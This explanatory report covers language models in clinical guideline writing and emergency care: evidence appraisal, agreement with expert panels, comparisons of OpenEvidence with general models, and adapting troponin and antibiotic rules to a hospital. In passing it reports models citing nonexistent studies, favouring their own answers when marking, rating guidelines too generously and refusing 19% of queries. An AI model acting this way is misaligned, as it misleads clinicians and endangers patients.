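Judging bias means deciding whether a study's methods could have distorted its result, for example because doctors could guess which treatment the next patient would get. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* compares GPT-4o with human reviewers of randomised trials. GPT-4o agreed with the reviewers on overall bias much more often than some pairs of humans in the literature agree with each other, but clearly less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 came closest to human ratings on simple checklists and matched them less closely on tools that require several linked judgements.

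Otto-SR did better, according to its developers, with agreement scores of 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.95 for observational studies, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.74 for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which emergency guidance relies on heavily.

In published results, tools that rate the certainty of evidence do better on some parts of GRADE than on others. Altammami and colleagues describe a classifier called EvidenceGRADEr that had an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency between studies. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A second tool, URSE, was 97% accurate for imprecision, 90% for variation between studies and 73% for risk of bias. Both are purpose-built classifiers, so their scores do not apply to a general language model. Imprecision is the most promising part to automate, since it depends largely on sample sizes and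 the width of confidence intervals. Experienced raters disagree about how much inconsistency is too much.

A systematic review ends with these certainty ratings, as *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains, and the guideline panel then develops the recommendations.

### Models compared with expert panels

Several groups have given a language model the evidence a guideline panel used and compared the model's recommendations with the panel's. In *From Evidence to Recommendations With Large Language Models*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025) drew one recommendation at random from each of several health and lifestyle guidelines and gave the supporting evidence to five models: ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet, Bard, ChatGLM-4 and Kimi. Average consistency across six recommendations ranged from 50% to 91.7%. Six is a very small sample and the models are several generations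 old, so the study shows little more than that the task was feasible.

The preprint *Concordance Between Clinical Practice Recommendations Generated by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger test, which compared a model's recommendations with those in Vía RICA, a Spanish guideline on helping patients recover faster from surgery. The guideline's 2026 edition contains 103 recommendations in 17 groups. The researchers loaded the guideline panel's 617 articles into a retrieval system and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write recommendations from them. They matched these to the guideline's recommendations by two methods, which gave F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.69.

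Between 70% and 81% of the model's recommendations had a counterpart in the guideline. If the lower figures correspond to each other, and the higher ones do too, the model reproduced only about 54% to 60% of the panel's recommendations. This is partly because it wrote three to eight recommendations for every group, regardless of how many the panel had written. A department using such a draft as a checklist would find most entries reasonable and might not notice how many recommendations were missing.

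Both matching methods had weaknesses. One scored how similar two sentences were in meaning, but could not tell recommendations apart within a narrow clinical subject. Two sentences about the same drug can score as almost identical even if one gives the wrong dose. The other method used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written the answers, to judge 499 borderline pairs. Its agreement with two clinicians was 0.57 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians. This is reassuring about the marking, though a model from a different company would have been a better judge.

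*Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* (Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka, 2026) is more informative about where a model and a panel differ. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, an opening made surgically in the abdomen for the bowel to empty through. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 nine questions from the European Hernia Society's 2017 guideline, along with 52 clinical papers and two papers on guideline methods. The text reports full or nearly full alignment on six of the nine questions, but the table shows full alignment on four, a mixture of full and partial on a fifth, and partial alignment on the rest.

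Most of the differences arose where the evidence was very weak. The panel made no recommendation on watchful waiting for hernias that cause few symptoms, while GPT-5.1 weakly recommended it. The panel stayed neutral between keyhole and open surgery, while GPT-5.1 leaned towards keyhole surgery for suitable patients. In one case the model went much further and strongly advised against a collagen patch because of a single long-term series with poor results.

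The model's approach has some merit, because a surgeon has to either operate or wait, and a cautious suggestion may help more than none. Śmietański and colleagues concede that the reasoning about watchful waiting resembles what many clinicians already do. But a published recommendation carries authority that its evidence may not justify, and it can discourage the trial that would settle the question. The Australian chest-pain panel made a strong recommendation on very weak evidence. Panels thus differ in how much evidence they require before making a recommendation, so a model's agreement with any one panel partly measures whether it happens to share that panel's threshold.

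Agreement with a guideline is also weaker evidence when the model has already seen that guideline. Śmietański and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the 2017 guideline as a framework and told it not to copy the conclusions, but nobody can verify whether that instruction worked. Any published guideline may also be in a model's training data. Knauer and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the models' proposals in August 2025, two months before the official lymphoma guideline came out. The models predicted 36.7% and 40% of its 30 substantive changes. The task was also harder because the models had to find their own evidence and the committee rewrote much of the guideline, so the low scores cannot be entirely due to the models not having seen the guideline.

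The models also described modest benefits as practice-changing and presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany. They predicted that a new drug combination would replace the old one, whereas the committee offered it as an alternative.

High agreement with the panel is good evidence that a model can organise a body of research and produce a usable first draft, but it cannot show that the panel was right. It also gives every recommendation the same weight, so a model that matched the panel on 102 of 103 recommendations but got the dose of a sedative wrong in the other would score 99%. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because the panel may have overlooked something.

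### Running the whole chain

Quicker, a research system built on language models, is meant to cover every stage. It breaks a clinical question into searchable parts, retrieves and screens studies, supports the assessment of evidence and drafts a recommendation. Its developers tested it on Q2CRBench-3, a benchmark they built from the development records of guidelines for three diseases, to compare its work with what people had done at the same stage. They report that its recommendations were more comprehensive and coherent than those written by clinicians, and that one participant working with the system took 20 to 40 minutes to produce a recommendation.

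One participant's timing cannot show how long other users would need, or how many errors they would miss at that speed. A language model is most likely to outperform a busy clinician on comprehensiveness and coherence, but a coherent recommendation can rest on a wrong figure. The 40 minutes also does not include outside review and public comment, which took many months for the Australian guideline.

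Models may also make more errors in long drafts. In the lymphoma experiment, Knauer and colleagues checked each trial result that o4-mini-high quoted in its proposed update. The model quoted 11 of 13 results correctly in the first half of the document and 5 of 13 in the second half. The draft also cited 12 studies that do not exist. The same model had scored 99.2% when handling one study at a time. The counts are small, but they are a reason to have models write a guideline in short sections from verified tables.

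### How errors accumulate

Suppose a pipeline has five stages and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one recommendation in four would contain at least one error, even though each stage would look excellent when tested alone.

Benchmarks usually score items one at a time. At otto-SR's 93.1% accuracy, a table of 100 data points would contain about seven mistakes. Most would not change the recommendation, but a mistake in the main outcome might.

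If a reviewer finds and corrects 80% of the errors after each stage, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that the whole chain is sound rises to 95%. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the chance is 88%. A single check at the end would also bring it to about 95% if it caught 80% of the faulty chains, but that is much harder because nothing in a finished recommendation shows that a trial is missing.

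The 77% figure depends less on the stages failing independently than one might expect. If each of the five stages fails 5% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is 75% when failures never coincide and 95% when they always do. Shared weaknesses do harm mainly by making checks less likely to catch errors, especially when one model checks another.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted 384 items from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. GPT-5.2 was plainly wrong on 25 items and Gemini on 21. Both were wrong on 15 items, compared with about 1.4 expected if their errors had been independent (25 × 21 ÷ 384). The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of items, but the counts in its table add up to 339 of 384, or 88%.

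Gemini was also wrong on 60% of the items that GPT-5.2 got wrong. If two models with that overlap each erred 5% of the time, the second checked the first at every stage, and a person correctly settled each disagreement, an error would still get through each stage 3% of the time. All five stages would then be correct 86% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, that figure would be almost 99%.

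The true overlap may be smaller. The two models can give different wrong answers, which a comparison would still flag, and a mistake in the human reference answers would make both models look wrong at once. But ambiguous reporting in a paper is likely to mislead any reader, and models trained on similar text may well interpret it the same way.

Models can also rate guidelines more generously than people do. Altammami and colleagues cite two studies in which models scored guidelines on AGREE II, a standard instrument for rating guideline quality. In one, the model's scores were on average 12.5% higher than those of human raters. In the other, they were 22 to 60 percentage points higher, depending on the part of the instrument. When the text gave no details about whether a guideline group had consulted patients and other interested parties, the models tended to treat the consultation as having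 happened.

Language models are more useful when asked to look for specific faults. Knauer and colleagues used Gemini to search 28 recently updated cancer guidelines for errors and o4-mini-high to check its findings. The models found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline. They also found some substantive errors, including one in the formula for a leukaemia risk score that could have placed a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. The computing cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and people needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the results. Nobody re-read the guidelines in full, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

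Conventional software offers a check that is less likely to share a language model's weaknesses. Once a guideline is encoded as formal rules, a program can test it for contradictions and dead ends. Altammami and colleagues describe such programs finding faults that human reviewers had overlooked. For a flowchart like the Queensland chest-pain form, a program could check whether every combination of ECG and troponin results leads to exactly one destination, but it could not test whether the 3 ng/L troponin cutoff is right.

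### Which stages a group can delegate

Screening for randomised trials is the task with the strongest case for delegation to a model. A guideline group could let two models make the first pass, provided it has tested them on a finished review in the same field and has people check a sample of the discarded abstracts. Models can also make the first pass at data extraction, but a person should check every number that affects a recommendation against the original paper. A model can draft the search commands, but a librarian should run them and confirm that they retrieve the well-known trials.

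Bias ratings call for more caution. A model can serve as a second rater on randomised trials, where its agreement with human raters is within the range seen between humans, but the evidence for using it on diagnostic studies is weaker. Software can calculate imprecision and list conflicting results, so that the panel can spend its time deciding whether the conflicts matter.

The first and last stages remain with people for a different reason. They require value judgements, and more accurate models would not remove that need. A model can set out the options and draft wording for each, but the panel has to choose one and record why, so that a hospital with fewer beds or a different scanner can judge whether to choose a different option.

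## How accurate generated clinical answers are

Researchers have tested the accuracy of answers generated on demand using exam questions, blinded ratings by doctors and real emergency records. Scores range from barely 60% to above 97%, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Six kinds of error

Guidance can go wrong in at least six ways. The examples here concern chest pain and use the Queensland form as the reference.

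| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| False statement | The answer says a normal ECG rules out a heart attack. The form sends these patients for troponin testing because it does not. |
| Omission | The answer says a first troponin below 5 ng/L means low risk, but leaves out that at least two hours must have passed since symptoms began. |
| Outdated advice | The answer recommends oxygen for everyone with a suspected heart attack, once a routine practice. The form reserves it for saturation below 90%. |
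| Wrong dose or threshold | The answer applies another assay's limit of 5 ng/L and treats a change of 4 ng/L as reassuring. On the form, a change of 3 ng/L already means high risk. |
| Citation that does not support the claim | The answer cites the Australian guideline for a strong recommendation to use a troponin pathway. The guideline makes only a consensus recommendation. |
| Different answers to the same question | Asked twice about an intermediate-risk patient, the model first advises discharge with a test within 30 days, then further observation in hospital. |

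Omissions are hard to notice because every sentence in the answer can be true. A man who arrives 40 minutes after his pain began may have a troponin of 4 ng/L only because the protein has not yet built up in his blood. A doctor relying on the incomplete answer could send him home during a heart attack. Inconsistent answers cause problems even when each is defensible. In the last example, one answer follows Queensland practice and the other follows American advice, so similar patients would get different care without anyone having decided that they should.

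A citation can be wrong because the paper says something else or because it does not exist. Invented references now appear in the medical literature too. Newsbeast's *Εντοπίστηκαν σχεδόν 3.000 ιατρικές δημοσιεύσεις με ψευδείς παραπομπές* reports an audit in the *Lancet*, led from Columbia University's School of Nursing, that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of 2.5 million papers. That is only about one paper in 890, but the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. A tool that answers only from published papers could therefore cite a real paper that itself relies on invented references. A reader can confirm in seconds that a paper exists, but has to read it to check that it supports the claim.

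### General models against clinical tools

In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health in New York, reported in *Nature Medicine* how OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI compared with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site heise.

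| System | MedQA, 500 questions (% correct) | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) | Real clinical queries, 100 (average, scale of 1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google Search AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

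Claude and OpenEvidence differed by only 0.6 points, or three answers out of 500, on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The general models were well ahead on HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI developed that scores free-text answers against criteria physicians wrote.

The third test used 100 anonymised questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated answers from six systems for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 evaluations.

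An average rating reveals little about dangerous answers. Claude's average of 3.52 could come from 52 fours and 48 threes, or from 84 fours and 16 ones, and a doctor would much prefer the first. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but 100 questions are too few to find rare harms. If 1% of answers were dangerous, a set of 100 would contain none about 37% of the time. The reviewers' written comments are more informative. Reviewers often noted incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in answers from OpenEvidence and Google's search overview.

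UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Its average score therefore depends on how the reviewers scored refusals. If they gave each refusal the lowest possible score, the answers it did write would have averaged about 3.68, higher than Gemini's overall score. A refusal may be the right response when the library holds nothing relevant, but it doesn't help a doctor whose question has an answer.

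In an earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) suggested that retrieval might have hurt the clinical tools, since wrong or poorly integrated material can displace an answer that the model would have got right from memory. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers could not see inside either product. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that the general models are just stronger. Distinguishing between the two would require running the same model with and without retrieval.

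The two clinical tools' MedQA scores, 89.6% and 88.4%, were the same in the earlier version, which used answers collected between September and November 2025. The team therefore probably reused those answers when it switched to newer general models. This gave the general models an advantage, but it did not create their lead over the clinical tools, because GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already outscored those tools on MedQA in 2025.

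The HealthBench scores look less stable. OpenEvidence fell from 74.3 in the earlier version to 62.6 in the published one, and UpToDate fell from 75.2 to 61.3. GPT-4.1 alone marked the answers in the earlier version, while a panel of three models marked them in the published study. If the answers were the same, the change in marking lowered the scores by 12 to 14 points, about as much as the published gap between Claude and OpenEvidence.

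### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company alleges "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". It says the paper appeared after the company refused the researchers' request for programmatic access to its system to power an in-house medical AI. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* also reports the company's accusation of bias.

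Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests under journal and institutional rules, and he declined to comment further. In the 2025 version he disclosed consulting for Google, which makes Gemini. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the paper suggests hospitals develop their own models, so a plan to build one at NYU would have been relevant to readers. If OpenEvidence's account is accurate, the team should have mentioned the request. Even so, the 12 physicians did not know whose answers they were scoring, so a hidden interest would matter more for decisions such as which questions to include than for the scoring.

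The main objection to the method is that general models may have been trained on the questions and answers in MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. The journal's peer reviewers raised this objection, and the team responded by adding the 100 real queries. Such contamination is unlikely to explain the results on those queries, because the full set is unpublished.

UpToDate's publisher criticised the real queries as a limited sample that nobody could reproduce and that lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answer. This criticism is fair, because the researchers released their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the whole set. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that general models would also benefit from their fluent, conversational style when doctors rate answers as a whole. She and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro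 Center for Research and Education, still found the real queries the most convincing part of the study.

In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad dismisses the comparison as obsolete because the last tests took place in February 2026, four months before publication. The delay is a good reason not to buy a product based on its rank in the table, but a weaker reason to ignore the finding that products labelled as medical did not necessarily give better answers.

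### A retest with the opposite result

Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence did better than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. They used 620 questions that American doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week of that month, lightly reworded to protect privacy. For each question, one of 149 physicians, matched by specialty, saw two answers side by side and judged which was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete.

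The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures. Even against GPT-5.5, the weakest rival, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in only 45% of comparisons, less accurate in about 15% and equally accurate in 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy margin shrank to 9.6 points, so most of its advantage came from modest preferences.

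OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians contacted, 1.2% completed the evaluation. Those without an OpenEvidence account preferred its answers on accuracy by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders, so loyalty does not explain the whole result.

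The speed of the ratings is a bigger concern. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and make five judgements. That is long enough to spot an unfamiliar recommendation but rarely long enough to look up a dose. OpenEvidence had its widest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, but the physicians did not see the citations in the main analysis, so they must have judged the sources from the wording of the answers. Physicians who rated the same pair also agreed only modestly. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the measures and 0.09 on ease of verification.

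Length also affected the ratings. Every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer of the two, but only OpenEvidence also had one when its answer was shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. A longer answer may contain more correct detail, or it may just look more thorough.

The two studies contradict each other partly because their questions came from different sources. General models did best on questions that NYU's doctors had chosen to ask a version of GPT, while OpenEvidence did best on questions that other doctors had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Doctors may well use different tools for different problems. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

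The choice of questions cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. Feng and colleagues also tried 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14.1 points, whereas it lost badly on HealthBench in the NYU study. The studies used different versions and also marked answers differently. Specialists compared answers directly in one study, and models marked them in the other.

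Models are a weak substitute for specialists in marking clinical answers, at least without careful tuning. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' rankings did not help. The combined rankings had an average correlation of −0.067 with the physicians' rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. HealthBench gives its markers written criteria, which should reduce such bias but may not remove it. Feng and colleagues released their questions and answers, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reused all 620 questions to study self-preference in eight models.

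Neither study shows how often any of these tools gives a dangerous answer. A side-by-side comparison is especially poor at showing this, because two dangerous answers can tie. For a hospital choosing between the tools, a list of the harmful errors each one made on questions from the hospital's own emergency department would be stronger evidence than the rankings.

### Diagnosis from emergency records

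Most of these questions begin with a problem that a doctor has already identified, but an emergency doctor often has to identify it first. The best-known test of a model at this task used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians list possible diagnoses from the same written records. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which were o1's. The blinding seems to have held, since both scorers answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time when asked to guess the source.

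*Science* published the study in April 2026 without the word "superhuman" in its title. The study tested the earlier o1-preview model on written cases and o1 on emergency records, though it is often described as a test of o1-preview. OpenAI released both models in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

The published version covers 76 patients. According to the medical publisher epocrates, at triage, when the least information was available, o1 included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the physicians. The 2024 version covers 79 patients and gives the results at all three stages.

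| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at triage to three at admission. This suggests that the model was most useful for generating possible diagnoses early, before test results had narrowed them down. The early lead is an achievement, but two physicians are a small sample, and with 76 patients, the 67% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

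On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. In a separate set of teaching cases, its list at triage included a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider. This was not significantly better than the doctors' result. The share of cannot-miss diagnoses listed is probably more relevant to the safety of an emergency pathway than overall accuracy.

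The researchers gave o1 only text, so it could not examine the patient, look at a scan or see that someone was grey and sweating. For an ECG, it had to rely on whatever a doctor had typed. The physicians in the comparison also worked from text, so they could not use some of their usual skills. Gustavo Carneiro, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was a blinded second opinion, not real-time care.

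Wei Xing told the centre that the study has no analysis of where or for whom the model fails. Its mistakes might cluster among older patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. The sample also seems to have included only patients who reached the admission stage and nobody whom the department sent home, although deciding who can safely leave is a large part of what a chest-pain pathway is for.

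In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter about the *Science* paper, the Substack writer allenlimd calls the emergency experiment well engineered but disputes how much the benchmark scores prove. The letter quotes the paper's warning that existing benchmarks may overstate performance on the "messy" data of ordinary clinical work. Brodeur and colleagues were similarly careful in 2024, writing that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, immediate management and where the patient goes next than on diagnostic accuracy.

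### Admission, imaging and antibiotics

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) asked GPT-4 whether emergency patients needed admission, imaging or antibiotics, and found that it tended to recommend them more often than necessary. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* describes the same pattern in earlier work on admission, where GPT-4 had high sensitivity but low specificity. The model identified most patients who needed admission but also recommended it for many who did not.

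Unnecessary treatment and admissions can also cause harm. If 200 of 1,000 patients need antibiotics, and a model prescribes them to 95% of those patients and 40% of the others, 320 of its 510 prescriptions would be unnecessary. Those 320 patients would risk side effects and allergic reactions for no benefit, and the department would add to antibiotic resistance. Unnecessary admissions fill beds that sicker patients are waiting for.

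Models newer than GPT-4 have been tested on harder tasks. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models from 2025 with the decisions of 25 emergency physicians on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The physicians had assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step scale of urgency. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, matching the physicians' level for 61.7% of patients and differing for about 15,000.

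Some of those disagreements may have been the physicians' mistakes, because the study treated their decisions as correct. Still, exam scores would not have predicted the result. GPT-5 had answered 96.2% of the MedQA questions correctly in the 2025 comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, but GPT-5 Instant, a faster version, performed poorly on every measure in Thessaloniki. The UCSF study had examined decisions about admission, imaging and antibiotics. Of these, the Greek study covered only admission.

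### From a correct answer to a safe pathway

The Boston scoring gave credit to any list that contained the patient's correct diagnosis, so adding another possibility could raise the score, even though in practice it might lead to another scan. A clinical question is narrower, because the doctor has already decided what to ask. One of the 620 OpenEvidence questions was what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. A model can answer that perfectly even if it can't work out what should happen to the patient next.

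A pathway has to work for every patient who enters it, including those the writer did not anticipate. The Queensland form needs instructions for patients whose troponin is neither high nor low, those who arrive too early for the test to be reliable, and those who become unstable halfway through. It must also put the steps in the right order, specify who acts and by when, and use consistent thresholds. Staff may follow it at three in the morning without asking further questions, so a missing instruction can do as much harm as a false statement.

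Even at Gemini's exam score of 97.4%, a pathway with 40 instructions would contain about one wrong instruction on average. This is only a rough estimate, because exam questions and pathway instructions differ in difficulty. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer in a list of options, which the writer of a pathway doesn't have.

A direct test would give a model and a team of clinicians the same complaint and the same evidence, and ask each for a complete pathway. Assessors who did not know who wrote each pathway would then apply both to the records of past patients. They would count the heart attacks among patients sent home, the unnecessary admissions and tests, and the patients for whom the pathway gave no instruction or conflicting ones. The test would need many patients. If one pathway missed 5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients and the other missed 10, a sample of 200 would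 show about one miss for the first and two for the second, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

Records cannot reveal every problem, so experts would also have to rate the harm that each instruction or omission could cause. The NOHARM study offers a possible model. According to OpenEvidence (2026), ARISE, a research network led by Stanford and Harvard physicians, collected 12,747 expert annotations on 4,249 possible clinical actions for the study, or three per action. The company says the benchmarking has not been peer reviewed. Assessors who applied this method to a pathway could treat a missing ECG as more serious than a missing leaflet.

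The assessors would check every dose, threshold and citation against its source and ask the model for the same pathway several times. They would then check whether the drafts send the same patients to the same place, because wording can differ without consequence. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 50 invented emergencies, some with misleading cues, and measured repeatability and safety as well as accuracy. Pathway tests also need cases with misleading cues, because almost any draft will work for a patient with textbook symptoms.

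## What a pathway has to know about the hospital that uses it

A pathway that passes such a test in one hospital can still be unsafe in another with a different troponin assay or shorter scanner hours. Local adaptation means changing general guidance to fit one institution's tests, drugs, staff and patients. EB Medicine holds that only humans can supply the knowledge needed for this, but by 2026 several hospitals had tried giving a model some of that knowledge.

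### Local facts and where to find them

| Local fact | A step that depends on it | Where a writer could find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory assay | The troponin level at which a patient can go home | Laboratory manual |
| Antibiotic resistance | The first antibiotic for sepsis | The microbiology laboratory's resistance table |
| Drug stock | Which sedative to use | Pharmacy system, though a shortage can change it within a day |
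| Scanner hours | Whether to scan a suspected stroke here or send the patient elsewhere | Radiology rota |
| On-call specialists | Whom to call about a blocked artery | Rota, which may not show who actually picks up the phone |
| Transfer agreements | Where to send a patient who needs surgery | Signed agreement; only staff may know how often the other hospital is full |
| Staffing | Whether anyone can take a second blood sample exactly an hour after the first | Rota, minus that day's absences |
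| Patient population | Which diagnoses to consider early | Patient records, once someone has counted |

Much of this is already in writing, although the documents belong to different departments. Other facts would be easy to record, but nobody has. For example, a radiology system stores the time of every request and every scan, so a hospital could calculate how long patients wait for a head scan at three in the morning. That figure is more useful in a pathway than the official opening hours.

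Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because staff learn it by doing the work and may not think to mention it. They may know that blood samples taken at shift change sit in a tray for 40 minutes, or that the hospital across town accepts patients faster when a senior doctor makes the call. The difficulty is knowing what to ask, since anyone can write down such details once staff mention them. *A mixed methods evaluation of an antimicrobial prescribing clinical decision support system* lists a poor match with real decision-making among the major barriers to adopting such systems.

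### One troponin reading on three assays

Some troponin tests detect troponin T and others troponin I, and the manufacturers use different antibodies, so 8 ng/L on one machine does not mean the same as 8 ng/L on another. The European Society of Cardiology's *2023 ESC Guidelines for the management of acute coronary syndromes* (Byrne, Rossello and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists separate cut-offs for each test. The table shows three of them, in ng/L, for blood samples taken an hour apart.

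| Assay | Rule out on the first sample | Rule out after the second sample | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens Dimension EXL (troponin I) | Below 9 | First below 9, change below 5 | First at least 160, or change at least 100 |
| Roche Elecsys (troponin T) | Below 5 | First below 12, change below 3 | First at least 52, or change at least 5 |
| Abbott Architect (troponin I) | Below 4 | First below 5, change below 2 | First at least 64, or change at least 6 |

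Suppose a patient with a normal ECG has a first troponin reading of 8 ng/L four hours after the pain began. On the Siemens assay, the guideline rules out a heart attack at once. On the Roche assay, the patient needs a second sample, and the guideline rules out a heart attack if the two readings differ by less than 3 ng/L. On the Abbott assay, 8 is above both rule-out limits, so the patient stays for observation even if the second reading is identical.

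If the second reading is 13, the rise of 5 ng/L classifies the Roche patient as high risk. The same rise is just below the Abbott limit of 6, so the Abbott patient remains under observation, while the Siemens patient may already have been discharged. A hospital with the Abbott assay that copied the Siemens cut-off of 9 would discharge patients with first readings of 4 to 8 after a single sample, although the guideline requires at least one more.

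Local facts also affect one another. The European rule specifies when staff draw the blood, so a slow laboratory does not invalidate it, but a shortage of nurses might. A department that cannot draw a sample at one hour could switch to the two-hour version, but Byrne and colleagues give complete two-hour cut-offs for only four of their nine assays, including the Roche and Abbott tests above. They list none for the Dimension EXL and mark several values for each of the other four as "to be determined". They also limit the rapid rules to assays on which researchers have validated them, so a hospital with any other assay needs a different strategy.

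The Australian guideline makes the local step explicit. *ACS Reference Guide 3* prints its flowchart with the letters A to E in place of thresholds, and a table in *ACS Reference Guide* gives the values for each assay. Once someone has named the assay, a spreadsheet could fill in the values. A language model could too, provided that it left the table's "TBD" entries unchanged. If it replaced one with a plausible number, it would produce a dangerous flowchart that looked complete.

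### How a resistance table changes the first antibiotic

Doctors have to start treating a severe infection before the laboratory can identify the bacterium, so they choose a drug that is likely to work. They can consult an antibiogram, a table showing the share of bacteria grown from a hospital's patients that each antibiotic can stop.

*2025 Guideline on Management and Treatment of Complicated Urinary Tract Infections* (Trautner, Cortés-Penfield and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for choosing an antibiotic for the Infectious Diseases Society of America. According to emDocs' *Guideline Update*, doctors look at the patient's recent urine cultures and antibiotics, then at allergies and drug interactions. If the patient has sepsis, they also use an antibiogram. The education publisher Decera Clinical says the drug should cover at least 80% of isolates (bacteria grown from patients' samples)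 in sepsis, and at least 90% in septic shock, when blood pressure falls dangerously low.

UCSF reports that in 2025 the common hospital antibiotic ceftriaxone was effective against 86% of 554 samples of *E. coli*, the usual cause of urinary infections, from adult outpatients. Nebraska Medical Center's *Emergency Department (ED)* table puts it at 91% of 1,405 samples of the most common urinary bacterium, presumably also *E. coli*. Ceftriaxone therefore passes the test for septic shock in Nebraska but not in San Francisco, where the doctor would need a broader drug. It passes the test for sepsis without shock in both places.

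The comparison is only an illustration, because both tables cover people who were well enough to be treated outside hospital. Septic patients may carry more resistant bacteria, and *E. coli* is not the only possible cause of their infection. Nebraska also passes only narrowly, since its true figure, allowing for chance, could be from about 89% to 92%.

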